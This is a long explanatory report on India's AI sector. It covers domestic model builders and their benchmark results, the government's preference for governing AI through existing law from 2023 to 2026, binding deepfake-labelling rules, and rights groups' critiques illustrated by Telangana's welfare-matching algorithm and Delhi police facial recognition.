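BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, began with PARAM-1, a 2.9-billion-parameter model trained on Hindi and English. Its successor, Param2, has 17 billion parameters, uses 2.4 billion at a time, and covers English and all 22 scheduled languages, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026). That paper presents a small model trained from scratch with Tamil as its main language.

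*BHRAM-IL* (2025) describes Krutrim's later model, Krutrim-2, as trained mainly on Indian languages with an emphasis on factual accuracy. Krutrim's researchers have also published a method for a much better tokenizer, but they had not released the tokenizer itself when Shravan and Arimbur's team ran their tests, so neither could check it.

AI4Bharat's main contribution is the training text, translation models and test sets that the others use. These get less attention than a new chatbot but are probably harder to replace.

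The IndiaAI Mission pays for much of the computing. By March 2026 it had approved 190 projects, including 78 from government bodies and 46 from start-ups and small firms, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Approved projects pay around 65 rupees an hour for each chip, which Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission* puts at about a third of the global average. The mission chose the 12 model builders from more than 500 proposals. It had promised a national language model by the end of 2025, but Sarvam's launch came seven weeks after that deadline.

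The government values its support for Sarvam at 2.47 billion rupees, or about $26 million. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that, according to Kumar, none of it went to Sarvam directly, because the government pays the subsidy to the companies that own the chips. Either way, the sum is closer to the budget of the $10 million team Altman was asked about than to the billions that American companies spend.

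### What the tests show

It is hard to say how good these models are. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the Indian developers have no major benchmark, or standard test, in common and that most results come from the developers themselves. Sarvam doesn't even report the same benchmarks for its two models. Only the smaller has a score on MILU, a test based on Indian examinations.

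Translating an English test into Indian languages lets designers compare a model's Hindi with its Tamil, but the questions still come from an English-speaking world. New questions written in each language suit its speakers, but the scores can't be compared across languages. *IndicIFEval* (2026), which tests how well models follow instructions in 14 Indian languages, therefore includes both kinds.

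Sarvam's own test shows the limits of evaluating models with translated prompts. The company wrote 110 prompts in English, more than half of them on science, mathematics and coding, and translated them into 22 languages. It used Google's Gemini 3 to compare Sarvam's answers with those of rival models, and Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average. That is good evidence of fluency, but translated questions on subjects like coding reveal little about how much a model has learned about the places where those languages are spoken.

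Sarvam's models have done less well in outside tests. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports that the larger model scored 18 on the company's index of general ability in April, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a free model of similar size, scored 33. Yet in Sarvam's own tables the two are almost level on several well-known tests of knowledge and mathematics. Both Sarvam models also tended to guess when they should have declined to answer, which is a problem in tools that advise farmers or patients.

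Those are general tests. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), which is closer to Sarvam's specialty, asked factual questions in ten languages, and Google's Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam 30B in every one. Gemma answered 56.9% of the Tamil questions correctly, compared with Sarvam's 33.2%, and led by 28 points in Hindi. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sarvam, because Gemma uses all of its parameters for every token and needs far more computation for each answer, but users would still have gotten the right answer more often from Gemma.

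*IndicDBBench* (2026) tested whether models could turn a question into a working database query, which is roughly what an office assistant has to do. Sarvam 105B succeeded about 13% of the time on average across five Indian languages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded 48% of the time. All the models did worse in the Indian languages than in English.

The best result for cultural fit comes from *Inspect India Evals* (2026), where Sarvam-M scored 60% on Indian cultural knowledge and four foreign models scored between 10% and 30%. Every score is a multiple of ten, so the test may have had very few questions. Sarvam-M is built on a model from the French company Mistral, so if its advantage is real, Sarvam achieved it by adapting a foreign model.

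Indian builders have a clearer lead in speech, at least in the smaller languages. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compared the share of words that four speech recognition systems got wrong. In Hindi, Gemini 3 Flash and three Indian-built systems all got about 14% wrong, within a point of each other. In Konkani, Gemini got 81% wrong and the Indian systems between 54% and 57%. The Konkani test used only 11 minutes of audio, and none of the four would be much use to a Konkani speaker yet. Still, the results suggest that Indian work makes the most difference in languages like Konkani, which Google has much less commercial reason to support than Hindi.

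Sarvam has since improved its 105B model. The update, released on 22 November, averaged 73.9 in the company's tests of conversational tasks, Kanchwala reports, about level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). It costs less than a fifth as much as Google's model per output token. Companies use lightweight models like these for customer service, so the update makes Sarvam a serious competitor at the cheap end of the market, though it is still not near the frontier.

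### Build models or apply them?

Nandan Nilekani, who thinks most of AI's value will come from using it, has argued since at least 2024 that India should stay out of this contest. "Let the big boys in the (Silicon) Valley do it, spending billions of dollars," he said at a Meta event that October, according to Infinity Compliance's *‘Let the big boys in the Valley do it’*. He said Indians would use the results to create data and build what they needed. Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* reports that he still held this view in August 2026.

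His best argument is about how else the money could be spent. India spends 0.6% of its GDP on research, against China's 2.4%. Palit and Kaur point out that India has a poor record in foundational technology. The government set up a company in 1976 to make semiconductors, but it never produced the results officials wanted. Singapore took the cheaper course of training existing models further on South-East Asian languages to make its SEA-LION model, which large firms in the region already use.

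Manish Gupta, the head of Google Research India, "respectfully" disagreed with Nilekani, according to Telecom Live's *Google counters Nilekani; says it’s not LLM vs use cases*. The strongest argument for building models in India is about skill. A country where nobody has trained a large model has few people who can inspect a foreign one, alter it, or replace it if the supplier withdraws. Kumar made a version of this argument in July 2026, saying India needed "our own ability to build models", according to *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). Engineers don't acquire that ability by writing applications, and developing it after a supplier had cut India off would take years.

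The 2026 results on language and culture mostly support Nilekani's position. Gemma gets more facts right in Hindi than Sarvam's model of the same size, and adapting a foreign model seems to provide much of the cultural knowledge. The exceptions are languages that foreign companies neglect, though even for these India may need recordings and text more than another large model.

He was less right about cost. Sarvam trained a respectable mid-sized model with about $26 million of public support, a small sum for a government that has budgeted 104 billion rupees for AI. The billions he spoke of are what it costs to compete at the frontier, which no Indian company has tried yet.

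Security is harder to settle, as Sarvam's launch of Token Factory on November 16 showed. The service runs models for other companies on chips in India. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that six of its eight models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's. Critics were dismayed that a company meant to free India from foreign AI was selling access to foreign models. Kumar replied that Sarvam had obtained the chips privately, without government support, and that many Indian firms need their data to stay in the country.

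It's a reasonable reply, but it weakens the argument Raghavan made in Bengaluru the day after the launch. If Indian firms can run Chinese models on Indian servers, they can keep their data at home without an Indian model. Nobody can easily take back a model that others have already downloaded. But a Chinese company could stop releasing new versions. A 105-billion-parameter model can't replace the most capable American models, and those aren't available to download, which helps explain why Indians asked in 2026 for access to Anthropic's models and for local hosting.

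Sarvam's answer is a much larger model. In July it announced plans for one with more than a trillion parameters, trained from scratch in India and priced at a fifth of what global rivals charge, according to Kanchwala in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. Raghavan said in November that it would come soon and would be used for coding, cybersecurity, biological molecules and manufacturing, but he didn't mention Indian languages.

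## The case for governing AI with existing law, 2023 to 2025

No Indian body licenses AI models, so Sarvam can release its trillion-parameter model without government permission. In 2023 ministers told Parliament that they planned no AI law. In March 2024 the IT ministry told companies to get official permission before releasing AI that was still unreliable, but it dropped the demand two weeks later after founders and investors complained. By the end of 2025 ministers had developed a full argument for governing AI without a dedicated law.

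### The 2023 statement

On 5 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Ashwini Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023). He was answering a question from Shyam Singh Yadav, an MP, about whether the government planned to regulate AI. A few days earlier, Sridhar Vembu, then chief executive of the Indian software company Zoho, had written to the government asking it to regulate AI immediately, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*.

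In his reply, Vaishnaw acknowledged risks such as biased decisions, privacy violations, opaque systems and doubt over who is responsible when AI causes harm, according to CIO Insider India's *The Government is not Considering any Law*. But he wanted to deal with them through standards and good practice. The Morung Express' *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country* reported that his ministry expected AI to have a "kinetic effect" on entrepreneurship.

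Within two months the government seemed to have changed its mind. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, indicated that India would regulate AI through the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000. Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) called this a U-turn. In November 2023 the government appointed an advisory group, chaired by its principal scientific adviser, to design an India-specific AI framework. The Digital India Act did not reach Parliament in these years, and Singh (2025), in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*, reported in December 2025 that it was still stalled. The ministry therefore spent most of the period without the law it had expected to use for AI, and relied instead on notices and amendments to its rules for platforms.

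### The advisory of 1 March 2024

In late February 2024, a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterized as fascist", according to *India advises pre-approval for new AI deployments by tech firms*. Chandrasekhar called the answer a direct violation of the rules for intermediaries and of criminal law. Google adjusted the model and said it was experimental and not entirely reliable.

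A general election was weeks away, and officials were already worried about faked videos. In November 2023 the ministry had told large social media platforms to remove a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected, or lose their safe harbour. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) recounts that the ministry sent all intermediaries a broader reminder in December. *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) describes the AI advisory that followed as part of growing scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the vote.

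On 1 March the ministry went much further, requiring companies to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users, according to the text NDTV reproduced. Companies also had to label these models' answers as possibly wrong, and the ministry suggested a "consent popup" to tell users this. If their software could produce deepfakes or misinformation, they had to mark its output so that it could be traced. They could not let AI discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. They had 15 days to report what they had done.

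The ministry's power to ask for all this was doubtful. The IT Rules require intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to keep unlawful content off their services. Sinha pointed out that the advisory cited no law allowing the government to approve software before its release, and that an advisory can only explain existing duties. Nobody had defined "under-tested" or "unreliable", and because every language model makes mistakes, a strict official could have applied the permission rule to any model.

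Chandrasekhar tried to ease concerns in two posts on X on 4 March. In one he said that the advisory applied to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. In the other he argued that a company that put a half-tested model on the open internet might face prosecution if the model caused harm, and could protect itself by asking the government for permission first. Sinha found this hard to follow, because no law seemed to let the ministry shield a company from the consequences of breaking other laws, and if permission was a benefit, it was odd to deny it to start-ups.

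Vaishnaw said the same day that the advisory wasn't binding and was meant for large social media companies. The IT Rules call these "significant social media intermediaries", which datenschutz notizen's *A Tale of Two Advisories* defines as those with more than five million registered users in India. The category fits AI developers poorly, since a company can train a powerful model without running a social network. The ministry had sent the notice to only eight recipients, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and the Indian platform ShareChat. Microsoft and LinkedIn received it because of OpenAI's models, according to Inc42's *IT ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout*. Sarvam and Krutrim did not receive it.

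None of this reassured founders, because the text was still addressed to all intermediaries and platforms, and a minister's post can't amend an official notice. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American AI search company Perplexity, called the notice a "bad move by India". Others said that only giant companies could afford the testing and the wait for approval.

### What the ministry dropped and kept

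The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, and MyIndMakers' *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* together show what changed:

| Demand | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested models | Yes | Dropped |
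| Report to the ministry within 15 days | Yes | Dropped |
| Tracing content to its "first originator" | Yes | Phrase dropped, but the marking must still identify the tool or the user who altered the content |
| Warning label and pop-up for unreliable models | Yes | Kept |
| No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Yes | Kept |
| Laws that AI use must not break | IT Act and its content rules | All laws in force |

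The new version was less strict about product launches but in some ways broader. IAPP noted that it expanded the consequences of non-compliance, exposing users as well as companies to prosecution. AZB & Partners observed that it included nothing the two ministers had said about start-ups and large platforms, so its text still covered everyone.

The advisory's vaguest parts also survived. IPRMENTLAW (2024), a media law site, asked whether a chatbot would threaten "the integrity of the electoral process" by stating a fact about a political leader. It also doubted that any AI company could promise reliable answers. If none could, every model would need the warning label. Google no longer needed permission to launch Gemini, but it was no better protected if Gemini repeated its answer about Modi.

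### Why the ministry backed down

In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, the Singapore-based researcher Karthik Nachiappan viewed the reversal favourably, as a sign of the "nimbleness and agility" of a government that wanted the economic gains from AI while keeping its social and political risks in check. In his account, officials had tried the advisory, found it unworkable and gone back to self-regulation, with "the hammer" nearby in case they needed it. He thought the advisory's main fault was that nobody could tell whom it covered or what would happen to those who ignored it.

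He has a point about speed, since Parliament would have taken far longer than two weeks to repeal a bad statute. But the ministry could retreat so quickly because it had acted without Parliament, which is also how it came to issue a demand with no clear legal basis.

Critics of the government were more worried by the power the ministry had claimed. The Quint warned that undefined criteria for approving models left room for arbitrary decisions, favouritism and corruption, which was especially dangerous before an election. The start of the episode supports them. A minister had accused a company of breaking the law because its chatbot gave an unflattering answer about the prime minister, and the demand for permission came about a week later. However, this explains why the ministry issued the advisory better than why it withdrew it, since a government that wanted to control chatbots before the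 vote would have had good reason to keep the permission rule.

The simplest explanation for the withdrawal is pressure from business. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*, reported that India was "walking back" the advisory after criticism from local and global entrepreneurs and investors. AZB & Partners also presumed that industry concerns were the reason. The timing fits, and the two main demands that India dropped, permission and status reports, were the ones that would have delayed launches or created paperwork.

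But Chandrasekhar had already said that start-ups were exempt, so the companies that gained most from the formal withdrawal were the large platforms, most of them American. Nachiappan expected it to encourage OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to bring untested models to India. Business pressure may have led to the withdrawal, but the loudest complaints came from small Indian founders rather than these firms.

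The ministry seems to have dropped what businesses disliked and kept the clauses that let it object to political content. Industry pressure and the worry about arbitrary power are therefore compatible, and together they explain the 15 March text better than agility does.

### From the January draft to the November guidelines

After this the government mostly left the question to experts. In December 2024 Rajeev Shukla, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, asked whether it planned an AI law and, if not, why not. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), Vaishnaw's written answer listed the IT Rules, the data protection law and the advisory group, but did not say whether a law was planned.

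Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, led the subcommittee that wrote the group's first proposals, according to USISPF's *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The ministry published them as a draft in January 2025. Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines* describes the recommendations as drawn largely from the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*, the subcommittee wanted a permanent committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries and a technical body to advise it. The ministry first gave the public until 27 January to comment, then extended the consultation by a month, and received more than 2,500 submissions.

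In July 2025 the ministry formed a second committee, again under Ravindran, to review the comments and write a final version. The members included officials from MeitY and the telecoms department, two fellows of NITI Aayog, a partner in a law firm and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for the software industry, but nobody from a digital rights group or a trade union. The guidelines list Kalika Bali, another member, as an adviser to IndiaAI, while the official announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), gives Bali's job as senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India.

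The ministry released the result on 5 November 2025. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) called it a "significantly changed revision" of the January draft. The change of tone is clearest in the principles. The committee now took its seven "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short guiding rules, from a report that a Reserve Bank of India committee had written in August for banks and other financial firms. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) sets them out:

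- **Trust is the Foundation:** people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it.
- **People First:** humans should keep final control as far as possible.
- **Innovation over Restraint:** where other things are equal, choose responsible innovation over caution.
- **Fairness & Equity:** AI should not discriminate, least of all against marginalised communities.
- **Accountability:** it should be clear who answers for what.
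- **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators should get explanations they can follow.
- **Safety, Resilience & Sustainability:** systems should withstand shocks and use resources sparingly.

Six of these could appear in almost any country's list. The third is more distinctive. It reads in full: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this is only a tie-breaker, and it favours only *responsible* innovation. A regulator with good evidence that a product was dangerous could restrict it without violating the principle.

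Regulators usually face a new product with little evidence of whether it is harmful, so their decisions depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. The committee told regulators to concentrate on "real and present harm" and threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary. This fairly clearly requires anyone who wants to restrict an AI system to show harm first. In March 2024 the ministry had taken the opposite approach, asking companies to satisfy officials before launch.

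### Voluntary measures and new bodies

The committee relied mainly on voluntary measures to reduce risk. Companies would follow codes of practice and technical standards, certify their own systems and publish reports on how they tested them. In return, they might get an official certificate, technical help, or a place in a "sandbox", where regulators let firms test a product with some legal immunity. The guidelines set no penalty for companies that didn't take these steps, though competitors, journalists and parliamentary committees might embarrass them.

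The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report failures without fear of punishment, and officials would learn which harms were common in India. As evidence built up, regulators could make some voluntary measures compulsory. This is a sensible way to learn about a new technology if companies take part. But a company has little reason to report a failure that nobody else has noticed, even if no fine follows, because customers and competitors may hear of it. The database could easily be incomplete and make AI look safer than it is.

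The committee proposed an AI Governance Group for oversight, a small permanent body chaired by the principal scientific adviser, with members from the main ministries and regulators. A Technology & Policy Expert Committee would advise it, and the recently created AI Safety Institute would supply research and testing. The Governance Group would coordinate policy and issue guidelines, while existing regulators would continue to handle enforcement. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), the group was formed in 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group, with a mandate to look for gaps in the law.

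The committee also backed what the government calls a techno-legal approach, in which engineers build legal requirements into the system itself. Its example was a scheme for sharing personal data through digital consent tokens. A bank's software can pass on a customer's records only if it holds a valid token, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the bank to follow the law. The committee thought the same method could control which personal data developers use for training. It admitted that such privacy tools can make a model perform worse, and that they do little to control what the model does after training.

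### The government's argument

The committee began by saying that AI could raise productivity, create jobs and bring services to people in their own languages, and that India was still at an early stage of adopting it. In December 2025, S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said that "under no circumstances do we want to get in the way of innovation", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025).

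The committee then argued that India should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The same model can help a bank assess a loan and a hospital read a scan, but the dangers are quite different. The Reserve Bank understands lending, and the medical research council understands clinical evidence, so each can set rules for its own field. This works well for specialised tools but less well for a general chatbot, which may give medical, financial and legal advice in the same conversation.

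The heart of the case is that Indian law already covers many of the harms. To show this, MeitY published examples with the statutes that might apply:

| Harm | Laws the committee cited |
|---|---|
| Impersonation by deepfake | IT Act; criminal code |
| AI-made sexual video of a child | IT Act; criminal code; child protection law |
| Training on personal data without consent | Data protection law; IT Act |
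| Misleading advertising for an AI service | Consumer protection law |
| AI output that uses copyrighted work without permission | Copyright Act |
| Discrimination by a recruitment tool | Laws on disability, transgender rights, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Tribes |

Deepfake fraud is the government's best example of an AI harm that existing law already covers. Someone who clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of money is cheating by impersonation, which is a crime whatever tools they use, so a separate AI offence would add little.

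Existing law is a much worse fit for recruitment. None of the four laws in that row deals with religion or age, so a Muslim or 50-year-old applicant marked down by a screening tool might have no protection under them. Even an applicant protected by one of the laws would have to find out that software had made the decision, and how, before they could use that law.

Another reason the data protection law was a doubtful example is that ministers cited it for more than two years while it was not yet in force. Parliament passed it in August 2023, and Vaishnaw cited it in his December 2024 answer as one of the safeguards against AI's risks. As late as November 2025, the committee wrote that the law would come into force once the government had issued the detailed rules. The committee also left open how far the law's exemptions let companies train models on personal data that is already public.

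On copyright, by contrast, the committee thought existing law might be too strict. The law's research exceptions are limited to non-commercial use and may not cover training commercial models. The committee suggested considering adding an exception for "text and data mining", the automated copying and analysis of large collections of work, with some protection for copyright owners.

The government also argued that a new law would do more harm than good at this stage. Krishnan said that India already had many laws and that the instinct should be to see what they could do. Udayavani's article said in 2023 that a comprehensive law might soon be out of date. The committee worried about burdening a young industry. These concerns are reasonable, but nobody had measured how much harm a law would do. The best evidence for them was the reaction to the ministry's March 2024 advisory, which mostly showed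 that founders feared a vague approval system run by officials. A narrower law, such as one requiring companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected, might have provoked much less opposition.

The committee conceded that existing law had gaps and proposed to fill them with amendments. It wanted the IT Act to spell out the duties of AI developers, deployers and users, since safe harbour probably doesn't protect many systems that generate content. It also wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection. That law restricts the use of ultrasound and similar techniques, but someone could learn the sex of a foetus by misusing an AI model that reads medical images. An Indian amendment could fix this problem, which a foreign AI law would probably miss.

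The case for using existing law depends on enforcement. The committee wrote that "timely and consistent enforcement" was needed to build trust and prevent harm, but it also mentioned "constraints on regulatory capacity" and noted that no single regulator was responsible for emerging technologies. This is the weakest point in the case, because broad statutes matter little if regulators lack the staff to examine AI systems. A new law wouldn't solve that by itself, but it could assign and fund the work, whereas guidelines can only recommend it. The government's February 2026 summary of the guidelines, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), acknowledged that voluntary frameworks can't be enforced, that liability was unclear and that users often had no good way to complain.

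The committee concluded from these premises that, "given the current assessment of risks", India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". On 19 December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, also told the Rajya Sabha that India did not yet need a "horizontal" AI law, one covering every sector, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

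The statement offers less than the title of that release suggests. Prasada also told members that the guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies with a basis in statute. Such guidelines can't prohibit anyone from deploying a system, and a company that releases a high-risk one has to comply only with existing laws. The assurance therefore depended on those laws and how well they were enforced.

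The qualifying words left the government room to change its mind, and it soon did. Khaitan & Co reported that in March 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI. By July the ministry was saying publicly that it might need one.

### Binding rules on deepfakes

Throughout these years the government was making binding rules about what people could post online. On 6 April 2023, the day after Vaishnaw told Parliament that no AI law was planned, the government amended the IT Rules. The amendment let an official fact-checking unit decide which posts about the central government's business were false or misleading, and platforms that kept such posts up risked losing their safe harbour. It applied to all content, whether or not AI had produced it. A judge of the Bombay High Court wrote that the amendment "takes the form of,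 censorship of user content" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2024), and the court struck it down in September 2024.

The ministry moved faster on deepfakes than its own expert committee. The committee's November guidelines described harmful deepfakes as a growing menace that called for immediate action, but recommended forming another committee to develop standards for identifying AI-made content. By then the ministry had already published draft rules on labelling. It issued the final version on 10 February 2026, and the rules took effect ten days later. *AI laws and regulation in India*, by the law firm CMS, describes them as India's first binding obligations specific to AI.

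The rules apply to what the ministry calls "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images and video that AI has made or altered to look real. Services for creating such material must label it and embed a permanent identifier where technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is AI-made and take steps to check the answer. After complaints about the draft, the ministry exempted phone cameras' automatic touch-ups and special effects in films. It also cut the time platforms have to obey an official takedown order from 36 hours to three, on the grounds that a viral fake does its damage within a day or so and that most companies can remove one in an hour or two.

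The ministry had already asked for labels and embedded identifiers in the advisory of 15 March 2024. Less than two years later, a platform that ignored the same demand could lose its safe harbour.

"Reluctance" therefore fairly describes the government's attitude to a general AI law, but not its conduct towards online platforms. It also regulated some other fields. The Reserve Bank's 2022 guidelines on digital lending already required openness and accountability when software decides on a loan, and CERT-In's six-hour deadline for reporting security breaches covers AI systems. But the government avoided putting general duties on the companies that build models, or on the employers, landlords and public offices that use them to make decisions about people.

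This pattern has innocent explanations. Deepfakes are easy to recognise as harmful, and their victims include film stars and politicians whom ministers can hardly ignore. Platforms are few and easy to find. The ministry can also amend the IT Rules itself, whereas a new statute has to pass through Parliament. Many other governments have chosen to require labels on AI-made content, so the rules aren't in themselves evidence that the government wants to censor.

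Rights groups suspect the government's motives, since rules on content add to the state's power over speech while a general AI law might limit its own use of AI. Amnesty International (2026) objected in April that the ministry's next proposed amendments would extend censorship to ordinary users. The fact-checking amendment and the Gemini affair give that suspicion some support, because in both cases officials acted over statements about the government.

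## The case for binding rules to protect rights

Many of the same critics who worry about censorship also worry about how the state uses AI. Indian police already use it to pick faces out of crowds, and state governments use it to help decide who gets subsidized grain or a pension. The Internet Freedom Foundation, Amnesty International and several Indian scholars of technology and law consider these uses the pressing danger, because they can lead to surveillance, discrimination and the loss of benefits people need to live.

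They also argue that voluntary guidelines can't prevent such harm, especially when the state causes it. A company might follow a code of practice to keep its customers, but a pensioner can't switch to another state government, so she needs a right that a court will enforce.

### The Foundation's objections to the 2025 guidelines

The Internet Freedom Foundation set out its objections in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* in November 2025. It first objected to the principle of "innovation over restraint", which it reads as a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are unsure. It argues that if officials act only on harms that have already appeared, people who depend on the state for essential services become "de facto test subjects". Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India’s New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* similarly argues that the principle could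 weaken the safeguards around it.

The Foundation also objected to MeitY's plan to try the voluntary measures first and consider making some of them compulsory only if they proved inadequate over the next nine to 12 months. It argued that principles such as fairness tend to remain aspirations without a statute, penalties and independent oversight.

It wanted the guidelines to rest on the constitutional rights to equality, free expression, and life and liberty, which the Supreme Court has held to include privacy. MeitY wrote instead about ethics and responsible innovation. The difference matters because people can go straight to a high court when the state violates their fundamental rights, but may have no remedy beyond complaining when irresponsible innovation harms them.

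Another weakness was that the new oversight bodies would have no legally guaranteed independence, no reserved seats for affected communities and no clear power to stop a harmful system. The Foundation slightly overstated its case when it described them all as under MeitY's influence. The committee wanted the principal scientific adviser, who is outside the ministry, to chair the main one, though even that chair couldn't order a police force to switch off its cameras.

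The Foundation was also wary of the techno-legal approach. Giving every participant in an AI system a permanent digital identity could help establish who caused a harm, but combining these identities with Aadhaar could also extend surveillance.

Its most important objection was that public bodies would have no special duties. It had wanted the government to meet a higher standard than business, and listed what was missing: a public register of the algorithms used in welfare and policing, a right to deal with a human for essential services, and an ombudsman or tribunal for people harmed by algorithms. MeitY praised New Zealand's charter on government algorithms but did not propose a binding Indian version.

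The Foundation said that Parliament had already weakened the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request official records. Officials had also placed Digi Yatra, the facial recognition scheme for air passengers, outside the Act because a private non-profit runs it. It also said that MeitY required no tests for discrimination by caste or gender, and no offline alternative for people whom an automated service fails.

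The Foundation did credit MeitY with improving on its January draft, especially on labelling AI content. Sinha was harsher in *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing*, concluding that the guidelines let the government claim to have a framework before the February summit and otherwise "do not achieve much".

### Samagra Vedika

Telangana's Samagra Vedika system is an example of what these critics have in mind. The system, from the company Posidex Technologies, began in 2016 as a tool for police in Hyderabad, the state capital, to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food rations the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation for Al Jazeera.

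A family could not get subsidised grain if it owned a car or a member had a regular job. Officials used to check by visiting families. Samagra Vedika instead searched up to 30 government databases for records of the same person. Matching these records is difficult because the databases have no common identifier and clerks spell the same name differently, such as "Murali" and "Muralee".

Amnesty International (2024) explains that the method, called entity resolution, starts by discarding pairs of records that obviously don't match. The software then compares the records in each remaining pair on details such as name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, and scores how likely they are to describe the same person. Finally, it groups matching records into a profile.

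Someone has to choose the score that counts as a match. The lower the cut-off, the more car owners claiming rations the software catches, but the more poor families it wrongly links to strangers' cars. Amnesty argues that governments have a financial reason to set it low, because they buy such software to save money, and Posidex advertised savings of a few billion rupees a year. This is an argument about incentives, and nobody outside the state government and the company knows what cut-off Telangana chose.

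Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her ration card in 2016. In 2021 officials rejected her application for a new one because the system had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. She found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong, then told her the family earned too much, which the investigation found to be untrue.

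Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of the cancellations, since the state did not have it for the first two years. In April 2022, in a case brought by the activist S. Q. Masood, the Supreme Court ordered officials to check in person the roughly 1.9 million cards cancelled since 2016. According to The News Minute, the judges said the state should have been more cautious.

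By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for rechecking and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5%. The investigation treats this as a minimum error rate, but it could be too high, because families who applied probably had better claims than those who did not. It could also be too low, because officials who trusted the software may have turned down good claims, and some wronged families may never have heard about the recheck. Even so, the approvals show that more than 15,000 households had lost cards they were entitled to, and over half the applications had yet to be processed.

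The state said it tagged a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases and had corrected most of these errors. In 2019 Jayesh Ranjan, the head of its IT department, put the system's accuracy at about 96%, according to The Reporters' Collective (2020). If that means 4% of people have a faulty profile, 1.2 million of the state's 30 million residents would be affected.

Ranjan's better argument was that the old visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That was a real problem, and critics of the software shouldn't assume a human inspector would have been fair. But a family could at least argue with an inspector, whereas Masood said local officials now "just don't know" why a family has lost its card.

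Outsiders couldn't find out either. Telangana refused to release the source code, saying Posidex had rights over it. Amnesty then spent a year preparing to test EntityMatch, the general product behind Samagra Vedika, with invented records, but gave up because access cost too much.

Other states have built similar databases. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes one in Haryana that marked living people as dead.

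### Facial recognition in Delhi

Samagra Vedika moved from policing into welfare, and Delhi's facial recognition moved in the opposite direction. In January 2018, the Delhi High Court directed the police to use it for a welfare purpose, finding missing children, according to Carnegie Endowment (2020).

Two years later the police used it to identify suspects in the deadly riots of February 2020. The police commissioner at the time said that officers had used it to identify 137 of the 231 people arrested from video, Coda Story reported. Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025) found people whom police had arrested on a face match alone, without solid supporting evidence. A senior officer told ThePrint that the investigations had been meticulous and impartial and officers had screened over 900 video clips.

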